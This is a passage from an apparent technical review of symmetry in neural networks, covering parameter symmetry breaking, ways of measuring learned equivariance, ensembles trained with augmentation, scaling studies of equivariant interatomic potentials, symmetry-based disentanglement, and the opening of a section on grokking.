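Permutations and sign flips are not continuous, so they don't give conserved quantities, but they still affect training. If two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical at every step, whatever the step size. The layer can then learn only what a layer with one unit fewer could learn.

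In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) build a general account of learning on this effect. They call a weight setting symmetric if applying the symmetry leaves the weights unchanged, as swapping two identical units does. A network that starts with tiny weights is close to a symmetric setting because all its units are nearly alike. They propose that learning advances in jumps as units start to differ from one another, and that weight decay and the noise of random batches can later make some units alike again. They argue that these changes are the main reason networks learn in stages, match their complexity to the task, and form more abstract features in later layers.

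The one-unit example shows why small initial weights cause a plateau. Near w = a = 0, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially from their starting size, or stay at zero if both start there. Starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 roughly doubles the time before the output changes noticeably.

To test the account, Ziyin and colleagues trained a five-layer student network, with 64 tanh units per layer, to imitate a teacher network of the same shape. They sorted the first-layer units by the size of their weights and measured the distance between neighbours. The loss fell quickly around when these distances passed a threshold, and stayed nearly flat in between. Networks with quadratic and sine activations gave similar results. This timing fits the theory but doesn't show that symmetry breaking causes the drops. Units that start out nearly identical have to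 separate before they can learn different features, so we would expect the same timing under other explanations too.

The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task. Noisier labels, weaker inputs and simpler teachers all left more pairs of student units close together, both in ordinary networks and in a small transformer. These runs used weight decay, which favours symmetric states, so they show the combined effect of symmetry and weight decay.

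A more direct test is to remove the symmetries. Ziyin and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by adding fixed randomness that made its units no longer interchangeable. In the standard network, images of the same class ended up with almost the same hidden representation, a pattern called neural collapse. Without the symmetries, clear differences remained within each class. But both networks had ten dominant directions in their hidden representations, one for each class, so removing the symmetries weakened the pattern without eliminating it. The added randomness may also have affected training in other ways.

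Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry alone is usually not enough, since most of their examples also need weight decay or noise, and that some of these phenomena can occur without symmetry. Their experiments therefore don't fully support their claim that symmetry "primarily" determines all three kinds of hierarchy.

Ziyin and colleagues proved a stronger result for deep linear networks. Suppose two such networks, with different widths and depths, learn the same linear task, and each receives the inputs through its own invertible linear transformation. Once stochastic gradient descent has reached a perfect solution and its noise has settled into equilibrium, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale. Gradient flow wouldn't generally produce this match, because each network would keep the imbalance of its starting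 weights. The noise removes that imbalance, which leaves one geometry out of the infinitely many that compute the same function. This proves a case of the convergence that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but only for linear networks. Two small tanh networks also became aligned in an experiment, and the researchers leave a theorem for nonlinear networks to future work.

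## Do ordinary networks learn to respect symmetries of their data?

Some networks are equivariant to the symmetries of their data by design, whatever their weights. Others have to learn equivariance from examples, and they usually learn it only partly.

### Equivariance by design

Take a linear layer that maps the brightness values of five pixels in a ring to five outputs. In general it has 25 weights, where M_ij connects pixel j to output i. If shifting the picture by a places must shift the output by a places, pixel j + a has to affect output i + a exactly as pixel j affects output i:

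M_(i+a)(j+a) = M_ij for every a.

The weight then depends only on the difference i − j, which leaves five free weights, and the output is

y_i = Σ_j w_(i−j) x_j.

This is a convolution with the filter w. Convolutions are therefore the only linear layers that are equivariant to shifts.

The argument works for any finite group if the layer's input and output have one entry for each group element. Equivariance requires M(ug, uh) = M(g, h) for every u, and setting u = h⁻¹ gives M(g, h) = k(h⁻¹g), where the filter k has one weight per group element. For shifts, h⁻¹g is the difference i − j. In 2018, Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi proved more generally that a linear layer is equivariant to a compact group exactly when it is a generalised convolution. Their result also covers continuous rotations and data on spaces such as the sphere.

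Taco Cohen and Max Welling had already used group convolutions in 2016 to build image networks that are equivariant to quarter turns as well as shifts. The first layer applies each filter in four orientations, producing four maps. A quarter turn of the image rotates each map and moves it to the next of the four positions. Later layers combine the maps using weights that obey the rule above, and ReLU preserves the equivariance because it applies the same function to every entry.

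### Fitting a map between features

An ordinary network has no such constraint, so we have to measure how equivariant it is. We know what a quarter turn does to an image, but not what it should do to the hidden activations. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed estimating the map between activations from data. We run the network on many images and their rotated copies, then look for a matrix that takes the first set of activations to the second. For the absolute-value network, fitting a matrix for a change of sign would give the one that swaps the two hidden units. The matrix also has to work on new images, because when the activations have more dimensions than there are images, some matrix nearly always fits.

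*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses two versions of this test on pretrained image and speech models. One probe predicts the hidden representation of the transformed input, and the other predicts the parameters of the transformation, such as an angle. A good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

### The Lie derivative

A second approach looks at very small transformations. We rotate the input by a small angle t, compute the output, undo the rotation on the output if it is an image, and subtract the original output. The Lie derivative is the rate at which this difference grows with t, starting from t = 0. For example, suppose a network computes f(x, y) = x² + cy² from the coordinates of a point. Its Lie derivative for rotations is

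2(c − 1)xy,

which is zero everywhere only if c = 1, when f is the squared distance from the origin. If c = 1.1, a rotation by t radians changes the output at the point (1, 1) by about 0.2t.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) defines the local equivariance error as the squared size of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. If the derivative is zero in every direction of a connected group such as the rotations, the function is exactly equivariant to the whole group. A small but nonzero error guarantees little about large rotations.

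The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, so it can show which layers cause the error. If a network applies h and then f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). Each layer contributes its own error, which later layers enlarge or shrink. The sizes of the contributions need not add up to the size of the total, because errors can cancel.

Hu, Li and Lin (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types*, use a trained network to find symmetries that nobody specified. The condition for a zero Lie derivative is linear in the unknown small transformations of input and output, so they solve a system of linear equations built from the training data. The number of independent solutions is the dimension of the symmetry group. For f(x, y) = x² + y² there are two, rotation and scaling. Scaling counts because doubling a point's distance from the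 origin always quadruples the output. With a real network no solution is exact, so they have to judge which errors are close enough to zero.

### Aliasing, and what 410 image classifiers learned

Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance of 410 pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which are built from ordinary fully connected layers. More accurate models were more equivariant to small shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than the others, although convolution is equivariant to shifts by design. After training, transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks.

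The explanation is aliasing, which happens when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the pattern on it. A row of eight pixels can represent waves of up to four cycles. If a layer's activations form a wave of three cycles and the next operation squares them, the frequency doubles to six cycles, and eight samples of a six-cycle wave are identical to those of a two-cycle wave. When we shift the input half a pixel to the right, this false wave moves one and a half pixels to the left. ReLU and other nonlinear functions also create high frequencies, and layers that lower the resolution reduce the number of cycles the grid can represent. Tests with whole-pixel shifts don't reveal the problem, because the false wave then lands in the right place.

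Gruver and colleagues used the chain rule to trace most of the error in convolutional networks to these two kinds of layer. In transformers and Mixers, the largest source was the first step, which cuts the image into patches. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the layers' shares of the error were almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which is consistent with a common cause.

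Changing ResNet-50's design to blur activations before lowering the resolution made it more equivariant, but larger models, more data and better training recipes had greater effects. Some of those recipes contain nothing aimed at equivariance. Scale and training can improve both equivariance and accuracy, so the link between the two doesn't show that equivariance makes a model accurate.

They also tested a task where rotation clearly matters, recognizing handwritten digits turned by random angles. A pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on such digits, misclassified 1.14% of test images, compared with 2.28% for an early group-convolution network and 0.68% for the best network with built-in rotation symmetry. The transformer had the advantage of pretraining on other images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network design.

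### When the Lie derivative misleads

To compute the Lie derivative of a hidden layer, we have to assume how the layer should transform. Gruver and colleagues assumed that rotating the input rotates feature maps in space and leaves features without a spatial layout unchanged. In a group-convolution network, a rotation also moves features between channels, so the test can give a large equivariance error even when the layer is equivariant.

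Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the assumption by computing CKA, which measures the similarity between the Gram matrices of a layer's activations on the original and transformed inputs. CKA is 1 if the transformation acts on the layer by a rotation or reflection. They compared both scores on networks that process sets of points in the plane. Lower values mean more equivariance.

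| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network's features hardly depend on the input, so a rotation hardly changes them. Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, found a similar problem with networks that separate music into instruments. Networks with a lower equivariance error under resampling lost more quality at unfamiliar sampling rates. Lower error went with a smaller loss of quality only when they measured the error in the part of the network that does the separating.

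CKA can fall below 1 for the rescaled absolute-value network even though its hidden layer is exactly equivariant, because the layer doesn't transform by a rotation or reflection. A high score doesn't prove equivariance either, because it means only that the transformation preserved the geometry of the inputs.

Schlesinger and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on six tasks, ten times each. Data augmentation, which here meant adding rotated copies of the training data, made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks. It didn't help with colouring black-and-white photographs, possibly because that task depends more on texture than on position.

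*SEIS* (2026) tracked equivariance through the layers of networks that classify images or label every pixel. In the layers that encode the image, equivariance fell with depth and invariance rose, and augmentation strengthened both. In the layers that rebuild a full-size map, augmentation mainly raised equivariance (from about 0.44 to 0.63 in one early layer), which labeling every pixel requires. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that the *SEIS* score misses equivariance that moves features between channels.

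### A large pretrained model

DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels, is a widely used source of image features. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests it by transforming an image, computing its features, and applying the inverse transformation to the feature map. A linear classifier trained on upright images then labels each region. If the features simply move with the image, the labels should be as good as those for the untransformed image. The score measures the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

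| Image | DINOv2 | Version with ALiBi |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| Shifted, wrapping around the edges | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Upside down | 0.476 | 0.499 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0.456 | 0.445 |

ALiBi encodes position through the distance between patches, and in this version the distances also wrap around the edges of the image. The features follow shifts almost perfectly but not quarter turns or flips. Part of the loss may come from the test, since features that changed in a regular way under rotation would also confuse a fixed classifier. Even so, a user who trains a classifier on upright photographs can't expect it to work on rotated ones. According to the paper, this matters most in fields with little labelled data, such as materials science, where images often have no natural upright position.

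### Why an average of networks can be exactly equivariant

Augmentation doesn't generally make a single network exactly equivariant, but it can do so for the average of many. A small example shows how. The network

f(x) = a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x)

is invariant to a change of sign only if a = b. Changing the sign of the input has the same effect on the output as swapping a and b. This swap isn't a parameter symmetry, because it generally changes the function.

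Suppose the target is |x| and every training input appears with both signs. The loss then stays the same if we swap a and b. A network that starts at (a, b) = (3, 1) may pass through (2, 1) on its way to the solution (1, 1). A network that starts at (1, 3) must mirror it at every step, so it passes through (1, 2). At these points, the first network outputs 2 for the input 1 and 1 for the input −1, and the second outputs the reverse, so their average is 1.5 for both inputs. If the random initialisation makes both starting points equally likely, the average over all initialisations is invariant throughout training.

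*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this in general. The proof has three steps:

- Transforming the input of a network has the same effect, up to the matching transformation of the output, as transforming its weights.
- With augmentation, transformed weights follow transformed training paths, so a symmetric distribution of starting weights stays symmetric.
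- Averaging the outputs over a symmetric distribution gives an equivariant function.

The theorem holds for networks of any width and for compact groups. It covers gradient flow on all transformed copies of the data, and stochastic gradient descent with randomly chosen transformations. The nonlinear functions must be equivariant, and the initial weights must have a symmetric distribution, which can be a normal distribution. If the architecture allows a network, it must also allow every transformed version of that network. A convolutional network whose filters have an asymmetric shape violates this condition, because a quarter turn produces a filter that the architecture doesn't allow.

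Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, had earlier proved the result for infinitely wide networks and finite groups. In that limit, with squared error, the average output after training for time t has an exact formula:

f̄_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y.

X and Y are the training inputs and labels, η is the learning rate, and the kernel Θ measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the output on another. For a fully connected network, rotating both inputs leaves Θ unchanged, so rotating the test input has the same effect on the prediction as rotating every training input the opposite way. If the training set already contains every rotated copy of each image, this only reorders it. All copies of an image have the same label, so the reordering doesn't change the prediction.

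The formula holds for every x, so the average is equivariant even on inputs unlike any in the training data. It is also equivariant before training starts, when its predictions are useless. Exact equivariance of the average is therefore not evidence that the networks have learned the symmetry.

Neither theorem bounds the error of a single network. A single training run starts at one point in weight space, and *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) notes that a distribution concentrated at one point is symmetric only if the network there is already equivariant. Gerken and Kessel measured the difference between ensembles and single networks by training networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated. On inputs far from the training data, predictions varied across the four rotations by about 0.8% of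 a typical energy for large ensembles and by 82% for single networks.

Smaller ensembles come fairly close. Gerken and Kessel also trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, ensembles of 100 networks gave 15.2 of the 16 rotated copies of a digit the same label as the original, compared with 12.8 for single networks and 15.1 for a network with built-in rotations. The network with built-in rotations falls short of 16 because rotating pixels by angles that aren't multiples of 90° requires interpolation. In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, ensembles of 1,000 networks with asymmetric filters gave 3.66 of 4 rotated photographs the same label, compared with 3.89 for symmetric filters, so breaking the condition on the architecture had a limited effect there.

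Training 100 networks takes a lot of compute. For a small group, it takes less compute to run one network on every transformed copy of the input and average the results after undoing the transformations, which gives exact equivariance by construction. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that training a single network with augmentation and a suitable penalty can make it equivariant. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) extends the ensemble idea to networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights, and gives conditions for exact equivariance and bounds on the error.

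### Does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grow, because a large model can learn the symmetry from examples. Models of molecules are a good test, since the laws of physics have exact rotation symmetry. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Rotating the atoms should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces by the same amount.

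*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard transformer with a similar one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Both were trained on the simulated motion of colliding rigid objects, with computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant model needed less data, but augmentation closed this gap when the standard model could make enough passes through the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model was better at every budget, by a similar factor each time. These budgets count theoretical operations, and training times for the same count differed by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently.

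Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network grows with computation. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted the loss to a power law, C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation.

| Model | Exponent γ | Loss remaining after ten times the computation |
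|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| Equivariant, with vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| Based on distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| Equivariant, with higher-order irreps | 0.40 | 40% |

The order was the same when they measured training time on identical hardware. If two models have the same exponent, the weaker one can match the stronger by using a fixed multiple of its computation, but if the exponents differ, the required multiple keeps growing.

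Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained model the symmetry by adding a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. Each step then took about six times as much computation, and the exponent did not change. On a small dataset repeated 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting but only brought the exponent back to 0.14.

The four models differ in more than symmetry. For example, the one based on distances and angles lets four atoms interact in a single message. Varying the order of the irreps within the last model also raised the exponent, which is better evidence than the comparison between models. The largest models had to fit on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so we don't know whether the power laws continue at industrial scale.

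In practice, some developers have moved away from built-in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues point to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of proteins and other biological molecules, whose developers chose a design without built-in rotation symmetry and used augmentation. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained models trained on large datasets match the accuracy and speed of the best equivariant ones. They need more passes through the data, but each pass takes less computation. According to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), equivariant networks can be hard to optimise, which is one reason researchers keep relaxing or dropping the constraint. The tutorial also calls for more systematic comparisons. These results and those of the scaling studies can both be right, because the scaling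 studies hold more of the set-up fixed, while the unconstrained models in use have been extensively tuned and trained in larger runs.

A machine-learned potential must respect physical symmetries as well as predict test molecules accurately. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) check 64 pretrained potentials against exact physical identities. When they rotate a cluster of atoms, a model with built-in symmetry deviates only by rounding error, but a model that learned the symmetry still depends somewhat on orientation. These errors matter because a simulation applies the model repeatedly. Models with built-in symmetry can also fail, because many equivariant designs include rotations but not reflections. A model without reflection symmetry can predict a physically impossible stress in a mirror-symmetric crystal, and in a long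 simulation this stress slowly distorts the crystal's angles. Averaging the prediction over the structure and its inverted image removes the error but doubles the computation.

Learning a symmetry to high precision takes many examples. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that with randomly rotated copies, the error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. For models that are polynomials in the atomic positions, a carefully chosen set of rotations can make the symmetry exact, but the number of rotations needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the polynomial's degree.

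The benefit of a built-in symmetry also depends on the rest of the design. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) compares models that estimate the effect of small eddies in a fluid simulation. A convolutional network with built-in rotational symmetry beat an ordinary one at every dataset size, with or without augmentation. But among models that process only one point at a time, the equivariant one did worse than the unconstrained ones.

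*Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on turbulent flow became more equivariant as the dataset grew, even without augmentation. Turbulence contains similar eddies in many orientations, so the data already include approximate rotated copies. The effect was weaker near a wall, which singles out a direction.

Built-in symmetry can save computation on photographs. In *Quick ViTs* (2025), a large vision transformer with built-in symmetry under flips and quarter turns, trained with the DINOv2 recipe, matched the standard version with 61% of the operations. The best designs didn't impose the symmetry on every layer. Most photographs are upright, so a classifier that can tell which way is up has extra information.

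### Transformations and classes that are rare in training

A network that is nearly equivariant on familiar inputs may not be on unfamiliar ones. Gruver and colleagues found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers.

Learning a symmetry is harder when training shows some classes in every orientation and others in only a few. For example, a network might see cups from all sides but chairs only upright, and then have to recognize a chair on its side. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) studies this problem using the kernels that describe infinitely wide networks, and concludes that such networks have no general ability to carry a symmetry over from one class to another. A kernel method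 compares a new image with the training images, so having seen rotated cups doesn't help if a chair on its side resembles some other training class more than it resembles upright chairs.

In this infinite-width theory, the kernel stays fixed during training, so the network can't develop new features that suit the symmetry. Real networks can, and the theory doesn't rule out that some learn to transfer a symmetry between classes. Augmentation avoids the problem only if we know the symmetry in advance and apply it to every class.

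## Can separate factors in a hidden representation be defined by symmetry?

A picture of a cup changes when the cup moves, turns or changes colour. Many researchers want a hidden representation that keeps these factors apart, for example with position in some coordinates and colour in others. They call such a representation disentangled, but for years they disagreed on the definition, for example on whether each factor should have only one coordinate. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed defining the factors by symmetry, so that each factor corresponds to a group of transformations that changes one aspect of the world and leaves the others alone.

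### The definition

Let W be the set of possible states of the world. Each state w produces an observation, such as an image, which the network turns into a hidden representation f(w). A group G acts on W, and G is a direct product G₁ × … × G_n. This means that each element of G is a list (g₁, …, g_n) with one entry from each factor's group, and the entries combine separately. The hidden representation is disentangled with respect to this product if it meets three conditions:

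1. G acts on the hidden space Z.
2. f is equivariant, so f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g and w.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Z_n such that (g₁, …, g_n)·(z₁, …, z_n) = (g₁·z₁, …, g_n·z_n).

Under the third condition, a change of colour can alter only the colour part. The linear version of the definition also requires each group to act on its part by matrices, so each part carries a group representation.

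A constant f meets all three conditions, because every g can act on Z by doing nothing (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*). *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) therefore adds a fourth condition, that different observations must have different hidden representations.

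As an example, take an object on a 4-by-4 grid that wraps around, so that a step off the right edge leads back to the left edge. Its position is (x, y), where x and y run from 0 to 3. A network could simply store x and y. That would be disentangled but not linear, because a step to the right adds 1 to x everywhere except at the edge, where it turns 3 into 0. The linear version places each coordinate on a circle:

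f(x, y) = (e^(2πix/4), e^(2πiy/4)).

The positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the complex numbers 1, i, −1 and −i. A step to the right multiplies the first number by i, a quarter turn, and leaves the second unchanged. An object at (3, 1) has the hidden representation (−i, i). After a step to the right it becomes (1, i), which is the representation of (0, 1).

This uses four real numbers to store two coordinates, because one real number per coordinate isn't enough for a linear action. With only one, each step would multiply that number by some real a with a⁴ = 1. Then a would be 1 or −1, and the four positions could have at most two different values.

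The number e^(2πi(x+y)/4) is also equivariant, but it changes with steps in both x and y, so the definition doesn't allow it as a coordinate. In general, each irrep of a product group combines one irrep from each factor. Higgins and colleagues allow only the combinations in which at most one factor has any effect.

### Which factors?

The definition assumes that the group has already been written as a product, but the same group can often be written as a product in several ways. Suppose an object has a position x and a colour c, each with four values in a cycle. We can choose "step right and switch to the next colour" and "switch to the next colour" as the two basic moves. A network that stores x and c − x is disentangled with respect to this product, even though c − x mixes position with colour, because the first move changes only x and the second changes only c − x.

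Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assume the world has a natural product structure and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same. They leave the method to future work. Their definition also rules out some separations that seem natural. Turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order, so three-dimensional rotations are not a product of rotations about three axes. Rotations about all three axes must therefore share one part of the hidden representation, which can still be separate from colour.

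Observing actions doesn't always settle the matter either. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare a wrap-around grid of 2 by 3 squares, with one move along each side, to a ring of six squares with moves of two and three places. If we describe each square n of the ring by its remainders after division by 2 and by 3, a move of three places changes only the first remainder and a move of two places changes only the second. The ring therefore behaves exactly like the grid. (A ring of four, which Higgins and colleagues give as an example of a group that splits, doesn't. In a product of two two-element groups, repeating any move undoes it, but a single step around a ring of four takes four repeats.)

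Dang-Nhu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two assumptions. Each available action must belong to a single factor, and any two actions in the same factor must differ by a few repeats of some available action. For example, a step to the right has the same effect as a step to the left followed by two steps to the right. The moves on the ring of six fail this test, so the method always treats that case as a grid. They prove that their method groups the actions correctly once its training error is low enough, provided that these assumptions hold and the data include every transition in a finite, fully visible world.

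### Why still images are not enough

Suppose an object changes colour in the order red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds can produce the same set of still images, so the images can't determine how the group acts. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved this in general and concluded that the training data must contain transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation.

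With three colours, the same three points on a circle work for both orders, and only the direction of the turn differs. With four colours, a hidden representation that works for one order can fail for another. If red, green, blue and yellow sit a quarter turn apart, red and blue are opposite points, so any matrix that takes red to blue must take blue back to red. No matrix can then produce the order red, blue, green, yellow, because that order requires blue to go to green.

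Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built a variational autoencoder that learns from transitions. This type of network encodes an image as a short, noisy vector and learns to rebuild the image from it. They added a matrix for each of four moves to predict the vector after the move, and penalised the difference between the predicted and actual vectors. In a small wrap-around world with one disc, the learned matrices were close to the ideal rotations, with a mean squared difference of about 0.0001. But the researchers had fixed in advance which coordinates each move could change. Without this restriction, the matrices still described the moves, but the two directions were mixed together.

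Actions that can't be undone, such as eating an object, don't fit the framework because they can't belong to a group. Hidden objects are also a problem. Dang-Nhu and colleagues proved that the definition can't hold if two states look the same but some action would reveal a difference between them, so every factor has to be visible all the time.

### Objects that are themselves symmetric

Researchers often want to separate an object's identity from its pose, such as its position or angle. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, showed that this is impossible for some images. For example, suppose images have three pixels that shift around in a ring. The image (1, 0, 0) has three shifted versions, so the pose part needs three values. Shifting doesn't change the black image (0, 0, 0), so if the pose part must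 use the same values for every image, it has no suitable value for the black one.

They proved that no continuous encoder can achieve this separation for a finite group acting on the space of all images. The problem also affects nearly symmetric images. If we put a tiny mark on one corner of an equilateral triangle, turning it 120 degrees barely changes the image, but the pose part has to jump by a third of a turn. Neural networks are normally continuous, so they can't make such a jump.

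The proof requires the pose part to contain no information about the object's identity, which is more than the three conditions above demand. For a three-pixel image (a, b, c), let ω = e^(2πi/3) and

z = a + bω + cω².

Each shift turns z by a third of a circle, and the black image gives z = 0, so z can vary continuously even there. The image is determined by z and the sum a + b + c. However, the length of z depends on the image, so we can't freely combine the pose of one image with the identity of another. The objection therefore rules out a complete separation of pose from identity, but some hidden representations still meet the original definition.

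Bouchacourt and colleagues also found the problem in practice. Variational autoencoders trained on rotated images of the digit 4 mostly captured rotation in one coordinate, but with all ten digits, rotation affected many coordinates. Another network received the angle of each rotation and had two coordinates reserved for it, but after training on 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the input with a different, stereotyped shape.

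Their remedy lets each transformation act on the whole hidden vector. For ten rotations, they divided the vector into blocks of ten numbers, and a rotation by k steps moved the numbers in every block by k places. With this rule, even a linear encoder and decoder learned to rotate the shapes. They also handled shifts combined with rotations, which don't commute, by stacking such operators. The drawback is that no factor has coordinates of its own. The revised definition is also much weaker, since raw pixels already satisfy it because shifts act on them by matrices.

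Another remedy keeps the pose separate but allows it to have several values. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, split the hidden space into an invariant class and a group element, such as an angle. An equilateral triangle looks the same at three angles, so Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, trained a network to output a set of angles. They measured disentanglement by undoing known rotations in the hidden space and calculating how far apart the results were. On images of one to five arrows arranged in a circle, this error fell from 1.582 with a single angle to 0.009 with a set of five.

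The method works only for objects with finitely many symmetries, which excludes cones and spheres. It also doesn't fully remove the jump, because a perfect triangle should have three angles and a marked one should have one, however small the mark.

### What the learned actions achieved

Recent work applies group actions to robots and video. *MIRROR* (2026) trains an autoencoder on recorded robot data, freezes it, and then learns additional codes that fixed matrices act on. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) requires a video model's predictions to obey the group laws for motion in a plane, so that two movements in a row have the same effect as the single combined movement. Neither requirement alone gives each factor a separate part of the representation.

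Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested the full definition. Their method first learns an encoder and an unrestricted matrix for each action. It then uses the matrices to group the actions into factors, and trains a second network in which each group of actions can change only its own coordinates. It grouped the actions correctly in every run on four test environments: two versions of a coloured disc on a grid, and rows of two or three photographed objects that could turn and swap places.

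They compared the second network with earlier methods. The method in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) is given the correct matrices in advance. The one in *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) learns rotation matrices and penalises actions that involve many coordinates. The β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on the information it stores, is given only still images. The scores below measure how independently the factors move the hidden vector, with 1 as the maximum.

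| Method | Disc | Two objects | Three objects | 3D room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang-Nhu and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct matrices given | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Learned rotations | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| β-VAE, still images only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Untrained network | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The β-VAE scores 0.72 on the 3D room, a computer-generated scene with six factors, including the shape, size and colour of an object. This is a small improvement over an untrained network, which scores between 0.51 and 0.65.

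The separation also helped with predictions. In one test with two objects, the training data showed only the right-hand object turning. The disentangled network had an error of 0.000062 on both familiar and unseen turns. The first-stage network, which had unrestricted matrices, had an error of 0.000067 on familiar turns and 0.05 on unseen ones.

These results depend on each action changing only one factor. When Dang-Nhu and colleagues gave two earlier methods actions that changed three factors at once, the methods' scores on the two-object task fell from 0.99 to 0.69 and from 0.94 to 0.74. The new method assumes that no action changes several factors at once.

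For continuous rotations, the researchers had to supply the grouping themselves. Their network scored 0.97 on realistic images of a robotic arm with two angles, compared with 0.93 for learned rotations and 0.71 for the method from *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022), which also learns its matrices from transitions.

Other methods use less of the definition or more prior knowledge. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) learns which hidden components a transformation changes. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) instead needs a list of the coordinates each action should leave unchanged, and penalises any change in them.

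The researchers trained their own networks for these experiments, mostly on small synthetic scenes or controlled photographs whose factors they already knew. None of the experiments tested the definition on a large pretrained model. Dang-Nhu and colleagues list the lack of more realistic experiments as a limitation.

Work on pretrained models has so far addressed narrower questions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) introduces drawn scenes with four people and two animals, in two visual styles, for testing frozen vision models. The test checks whether the directions that reveal a factor, such as a person's position, stay the same when the style changes. It doesn't check whether moving a person changes only one part of the hidden representation. Language models form circles for cyclic concepts such as weekdays, but these circles don't show whether changing the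 weekday changes only one part of the representation either.

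## What do networks trained on group operations compute?

The networks in the previous section learned how a group acts on images. In a simpler task without images, a network receives two elements a and b of a finite group and has to predict their product ab. It is trained on part of the group's multiplication table and tested on the rest. Mathematicians already know the irreps of these groups, so we can compare the trained weights with exact formulas, which we can't do for networks trained on photographs or text.

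### Addition modulo p

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

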